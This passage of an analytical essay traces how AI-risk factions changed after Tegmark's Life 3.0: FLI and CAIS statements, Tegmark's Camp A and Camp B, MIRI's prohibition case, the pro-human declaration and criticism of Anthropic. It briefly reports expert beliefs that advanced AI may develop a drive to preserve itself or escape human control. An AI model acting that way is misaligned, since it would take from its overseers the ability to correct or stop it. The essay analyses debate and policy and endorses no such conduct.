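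| Person | Camp in *Life 3.0* | Latest known view | Does the label fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Digital utopian | Little said in public; Musk's 2026 testimony, in Roytburg and Aaj News, concerns 2015 | It did in 2015; unknown now |
| Richard Sutton | Digital utopian | Succession to AI is inevitable and welcome; language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence | Yes, but "successionist" is more exact |
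| Andrew Ng | Techno-skeptic | AGI is decades away; extinction warnings are mostly science fiction | Half: still unworried, but not about centuries |
| Rodney Brooks | Techno-skeptic | No robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, or that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050, according to Brooks | Mostly, though his dates run only to mid-century |

Sutton's view of language models shows how easily the camps overlap. He says in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) that a superintelligent agent must keep learning from experience after its release, and that researchers can't yet make this work reliably. A techno-skeptic could agree with both points, but Sutton concludes that a generally intelligent agent is within reach by a route other than language models.

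### The researchers missing from the map

Timnit Gebru is a leading figure among researchers who put the present harms of AI first, a group often called the AI ethics camp. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. Gebru later co-led Google's ethical AI team and lost that job in December 2020, in a dispute over a paper on the costs of large language models. (Google said Gebru had resigned.)

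Gebru's work is about who benefits from AI and who is harmed. Facial recognition, for example, can help the police force that buys it and harm the person it misidentifies. Asking whether AGI will be good for humanity reveals little about her position, because the question treats humanity as a single group that benefits or suffers together. Asking when AGI will arrive is not relevant to her concern, because a biased program harms people when someone uses it, however far off AGI is.

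Gebru fits none of Tegmark's camps. Gebru shares the techno-skeptics' doubts about the promises made for AGI but, unlike them, is worried about AI. The Luddites are also worried, but they oppose AI as such, while Gebru wants systems with a narrow purpose that engineers can test. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. They also trace the hopes of the utopians and the fears of the safety camp to one family of ideologies with roots in eugenics, which places Page and Tegmark close together. Their argument about testing, which many AI-safety researchers would accept, is stronger than their argument about origins, since an idea with bad origins can still be true.

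Tegmark also paid attention to present harms. *Life 3.0* discusses bias in software that courts used to predict reoffending, and many of the Asilomar principles concern fairness, privacy and accountability. But he sorted people only by their views on AGI, which hid a dispute about priorities that became much more prominent after 2017. Ng and Gebru both call fear of AGI a distraction, for nearly opposite reasons. Ng worries that this fear will slow useful AI down, while Gebru worries that it lets companies avoid responsibility for what their products already do.

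### Do experts fall into camps at all?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with a survey of 111 people. Most were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers with papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Field defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists.

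Field found two groups of beliefs that tended to go together. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off a misbehaving AI and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they tended to support caution.

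This division is more about control than timing, and it doesn't match Tegmark's camps. Ng would fit the tool view reasonably well. Page and Sutton would fit neither view, because they expect AI to have goals of its own and welcome this. Some respondents were closer to Gebru, including one who wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

The beliefs within each view are also less closely linked than the word "camp" suggests. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, but a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also gave answers that belong to different camps. While 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures total 119%, so if the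 same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, or thought specialists should do the worrying.

Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who find the subject silly have little reason to read about it. The few safety specialists in the sample, most of them from the fellowship where Field did the research, may also account for part of the correlation. Respondents rated the statements again after reading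 a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other new technology, but their opinions hardly changed.

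## How the middle camp lost its name and divided

By October 2025, Tegmark was writing about "the AI safety community", the name most of these people use for themselves. In *Life 3.0* "AI safety" had referred to the research, and it gradually came to refer to the people too. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for new AI journalists, describes an AI safety tribe but no beneficial-AI one. It traces the tribe to a 1990s mailing list of technology enthusiasts, the online forum LessWrong, and Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving and has put more than $530 million into reducing AI risk. It mentions FLI only for an open letter in 2023. The guide discloses that Justen's employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, but its emphasis on Coefficient Giving over FLI is fair in terms of money, since $530 million is 53 times Musk's gift to FLI.

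Opponents prefer "doomer" or "decel", a short form of "decelerationist" that spread with e/acc. Tegmark complains that people often ask him whether he is "a boomer or a doomer", as if everyone were either for AI or against it. The press uses "doomer" too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), about campaigners who recruit video makers to spread the warning, has a neutral headline, but its web address includes the words "doomer influencers". Like "Luddite" before 2015, "doomer" covers both people who want more safety research and people who want to stop.

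The old phrase still appears in a few places. The Future of Life Institute says on its website that it is building a community for researchers who want AI to be "safe, ethical and beneficial", and an organization called Beneficial AI Research endorsed a declaration that FLI promoted in 2026.

### From research money to a prohibition

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted money for research and said it did not want to slow AI down. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* reports 31,810 signatories. They included Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading lab paused, and Musk announced his new AI company, xAI, that July.

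Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which asked for much less. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The statement is more open about the danger than the Puerto Rico letter was, but like that letter, it does not commit its signatories to a particular remedy.

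The Future of Life Institute's next statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, did name a remedy. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable. When the statement had just over 50,000 signatories, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The latest count, in FLI's *Artificial Intelligence*, is 134,015. The statement's own website has shown 71,390, probably from an earlier date.

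The prohibition demanded in 2025 is narrower than the pause demanded in 2023 because it covers only superintelligence. The pause would have covered any model more powerful than GPT-4, which includes practically every leading model people use today. But the pause could have ended after six months, and the prohibition has no end date. FLI itself goes further than the 2025 statement. Its May 2024 position paper supports both a pause on frontier experiments and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence.

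The prohibition also reverses the burden of proof. Under the insurance argument in *Life 3.0*, the worriers had to show only that the risk was big enough to justify a modest research budget. Now the people who want to build superintelligence would have to convince most scientists that it is safe, and then persuade the public to want it. Public consent is a separate requirement from safety, so even someone who thinks superintelligence would be perfectly controllable could insist on that consent. People who mainly fear for their jobs or their religion can therefore support the prohibition too.

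In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi reports FLI polling in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. These figures suggest the prohibition is popular, but they don't show that voters care about it enough to change how they vote.

### Camp A and Camp B

That same month, Tegmark argued in an online post that the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". He wrote that its members typically say superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so it is better for their own company or country to get there first. Camp B says "don't race to superintelligence", because it would be uncontrollable or could lead to tyranny, human disempowerment or extinction.

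According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to favor voluntary commitments and self-regulation by companies, while Camp B tends to favor binding safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until independent experts have approved the results of its clinical trials, and he thought AI companies should have to meet a similar requirement. He expected such rules to leave plenty of room for powerful but controllable AI tools, including ones that cure diseases.

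Tegmark told the camps apart by comparing signatures. People from both camps had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but the 2025 statement "conveniently separates the two groups". He personally invited the chief executives of all the frontier AI companies in the United States to sign, and none did. He added that working for such a company doesn't show which camp someone is in, since an employee of one had told him that only fear for his career kept him from signing. Tegmark therefore invited employees to pledge to sign if, say, five or ten colleagues also signed. FLI's open letter of January 2015 had taken much the same approach.

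The test identifies supporters of a prohibition well, but is less reliable for identifying people who want to race, because there are other reasons not to sign. One objector at OpenAI wrote that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, or on how developing it differs from developing AI in general. He also feared that a ban would push the work into secrecy. Someone else who had signed in 2023 liked the condition about scientific consensus but did not want public opinion to decide the matter.

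Tegmark answers the charge of vagueness by saying that definitions can wait. He points out that legislators worked out the wording of laws against child pornography only after there was broad agreement that such laws were needed. This is a reasonable account of how laws get made, but the wording may matter more for superintelligence. Developers approach it through a series of useful systems, and they may not know in advance which one will reach it. A law would therefore have to set its limit somewhere below superintelligence, and many people who agree on the principle would disagree about where.

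Other critics objected to dividing people into sides. One worried that asking people to choose a camp would entrench the camps and leave less room for mixed views. Another was annoyed that Tegmark had ignored a common position: push for global coordination, prepare for a world where it fails, and don't expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Someone who holds this view could work on safety at a leading lab and still support an international halt.

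One critic proposed speaking instead of two plans, one to stop the race through international agreement and the other to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. A person could support both. But the critic was pessimistic about making superintelligence safe, and he thought far more money goes into safety work under race conditions than into stopping the race. He also worried that the public sees so many experts doing such work and concludes that the danger is manageable.

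Tegmark's defenders replied that the shared name had hidden incompatible aims, since some people in the AI safety community want to prevent superintelligence for now and others are trying to build it. They are right about policy, because a law can't both allow and forbid superintelligence. But the division describes people less well, because someone can vote for a ban while working on methods for detecting when an AI system is lying, which are useful to both groups.

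A small poll of effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good, supports the same conclusion. Many effective altruists work on AI risk, and one of Tegmark's supporters placed most of them in Camp A. Of the 39 people who voted, 60% wanted AGI never to be built or wanted a pause, either now or after some trigger. Only 5% wanted to speed up development in a safety-minded American lab. The supporter fairly answered that the voters did not represent the movement's money and power, and 39 volunteers are also a small sample.

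### Opposing superintelligence and opposing AI

The book's Luddites are convinced of a bad outcome and oppose AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI now come close to sharing that conviction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow an AI system through training and cannot choose exactly which goals it ends up with. A superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would use up resources that people need to live, they say, and nobody would get a second try. They expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, but they do not claim that a good outcome is impossible in principle.

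The second half fits them poorly. Yudkowsky started out as something like a digital utopian. In a passage from around 1998 that Justen quotes, he wrote that the meaning of life, for the time being, was to get "as fast as possible" to the Singularity, the point at which AI starts to improve faster than people can follow. He then spent years trying to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly, but never found an answer that satisfied him. Even in his 2023 Time article, where he wrote "we need to shut it all down", he considered an exception for AI trained only to solve problems in biology.

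Still, opposing superintelligence without opposing other AI is harder in practice than in principle. In the same article, Yudkowsky proposed a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and governments would lower that limit over the years as training methods improved. This would stop many systems that are nowhere near superintelligence, including some useful and harmless ones. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they think nobody can tell in advance which system will be the dangerous one. A company that loses a product to such a rule might still call them Luddites, though the word would describe the rule's effect on the company rather than their view of technology.

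Tegmark fits the definition less closely, since he wants AI tools and doesn't say that disaster is certain. But he and MIRI's leaders now agree on the main demand, which people can support without sharing the same estimate of the risk. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, a prohibition may be a sensible precaution, while Yudkowsky and Soares see it as the only way to survive. Tegmark and MIRI could disagree about the prohibition later if scientists reached a consensus that he trusted and MIRI did not.

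### The pro-human coalition

In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, not knowing who else was coming until they walked into the room (Institute for Family Studies, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, 2026). The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI announced on March 4. FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), said that the declaration defined the principles of a "growing pro-human movement". FLI's earlier release on the superintelligence statement had looked forward to a "pro-human AI renaissance".

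The declaration repeats the conditional prohibition and adds more than thirty other principles. Under these principles, powerful systems must have an off-switch and must not be able to copy or improve themselves. Developers should be liable for defects, and executives should face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm. Chatbots need safety testing before release, as drugs do, and no AI system may become a legal person. The preamble also expresses hope that "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" will bring health and prosperity, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of Luddism. Malo Bourgon of MIRI endorsed the declaration.

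The other endorsers include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the American Federation of Teachers; and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Russell, Bengio and Moshe Vardi signed too, but AI researchers are a minority. FLI spent its first years winning over leaders in the field of AI and is now trying to win over voters and politicians. CAIS has a similar campaign, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, in which online video makers with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers call for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

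### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that CAIS organized the statement. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reports that about 430 people had signed it by the evening after its publication.

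Tegmark and Soares signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc; Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for his doubts about language models; and Émile Torres, a critic of both the utopians and the safety camp. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

The statement's wording helps explain how they agreed. It says that Anthropic thinks self-improving AI could escape human control, but not whether the signatories think so. An accelerationist can therefore sign because he dislikes the company's hypocrisy or its lobbying for regulation. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), is blunter. In it, Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies", and the institute complains that in 2026 the company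 abandoned promises to pause unsafe development. The announcement also cites Amodei's September 2026 warning that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

Anthropic's defense, as a spokesperson told Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, is that it has tried to create "a race to the top on safety". The idea is to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too. In Justen's fuller version of the case, only a company at the frontier can do some of the research needed to make the most advanced systems safe. Such a company can also set voluntary standards that put pressure on its peers, and warn governments if it sees danger coming. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company claimed "some of the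 strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

This case depends on whether Anthropic does more to make its rivals careful than to speed up the race. Nobody has measured both effects. Anthropic weakened the claim about standards when it dropped its pledge to pause, because a voluntary commitment puts little pressure on competitors if the company that made it abandons it. But if Anthropic stopped alone, the others would probably continue. Anthony Aguirre, the head of FLI, partly answers this objection by asking Anthropic both to stop and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

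### Limits proposed by the labs

The leading labs no longer sound much like Tegmark's Camp A. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, a position that assumes superintelligence is not inevitable.

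They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that such a limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, presumably because such training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

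So two of the companies that Tegmark's test puts in Camp A are now discussing how to measure a limit rather than whether to have one. But Camp A's policies have changed less than its rhetoric, because an agreement among labs is still the kind of self-regulation he linked to that camp, and OpenAI's limits would let AI exceed human ability in stages without waiting for public consent.

### Why the label faded

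Nobody seems to have studied why "beneficial AI" failed to catch on as a name for the camp, so any explanation is inference. One possibility is that the term was too broad to distinguish AI companies from the people who wanted to stop them. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, describes the goal as "powerful and beneficial AI". That statement came out in the same month as FLI's call for a prohibition.

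The name was also closely tied to FLI. It was best known from Tegmark's book and FLI's conferences and website, so people who had come to the subject through LessWrong or effective altruism had little reason to adopt it. Probably the most important reason it didn't catch on is that "AI safety" was already the name of the research, and Tegmark used that term throughout his own book. People tend to name themselves after their work and would have needed a reason to switch. "Effective accelerationism" also began with a few people, but it had no established name to compete with and spread quickly.

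After 2023, FLI could hardly have used a word as broad as "beneficial" to distinguish a campaign for prohibition from the companies it wanted to restrain. By then "AI safety" had a similar problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", which suggests that people disagreed about who belonged to it.

The name "pro-human" more clearly excludes people like Richard Sutton, who would welcome AI as humanity's successor, but it may not exclude the companies for long. In the same article, Anthropic's spokesperson says the company wants to build AI systems that "put safety and humans at the center".
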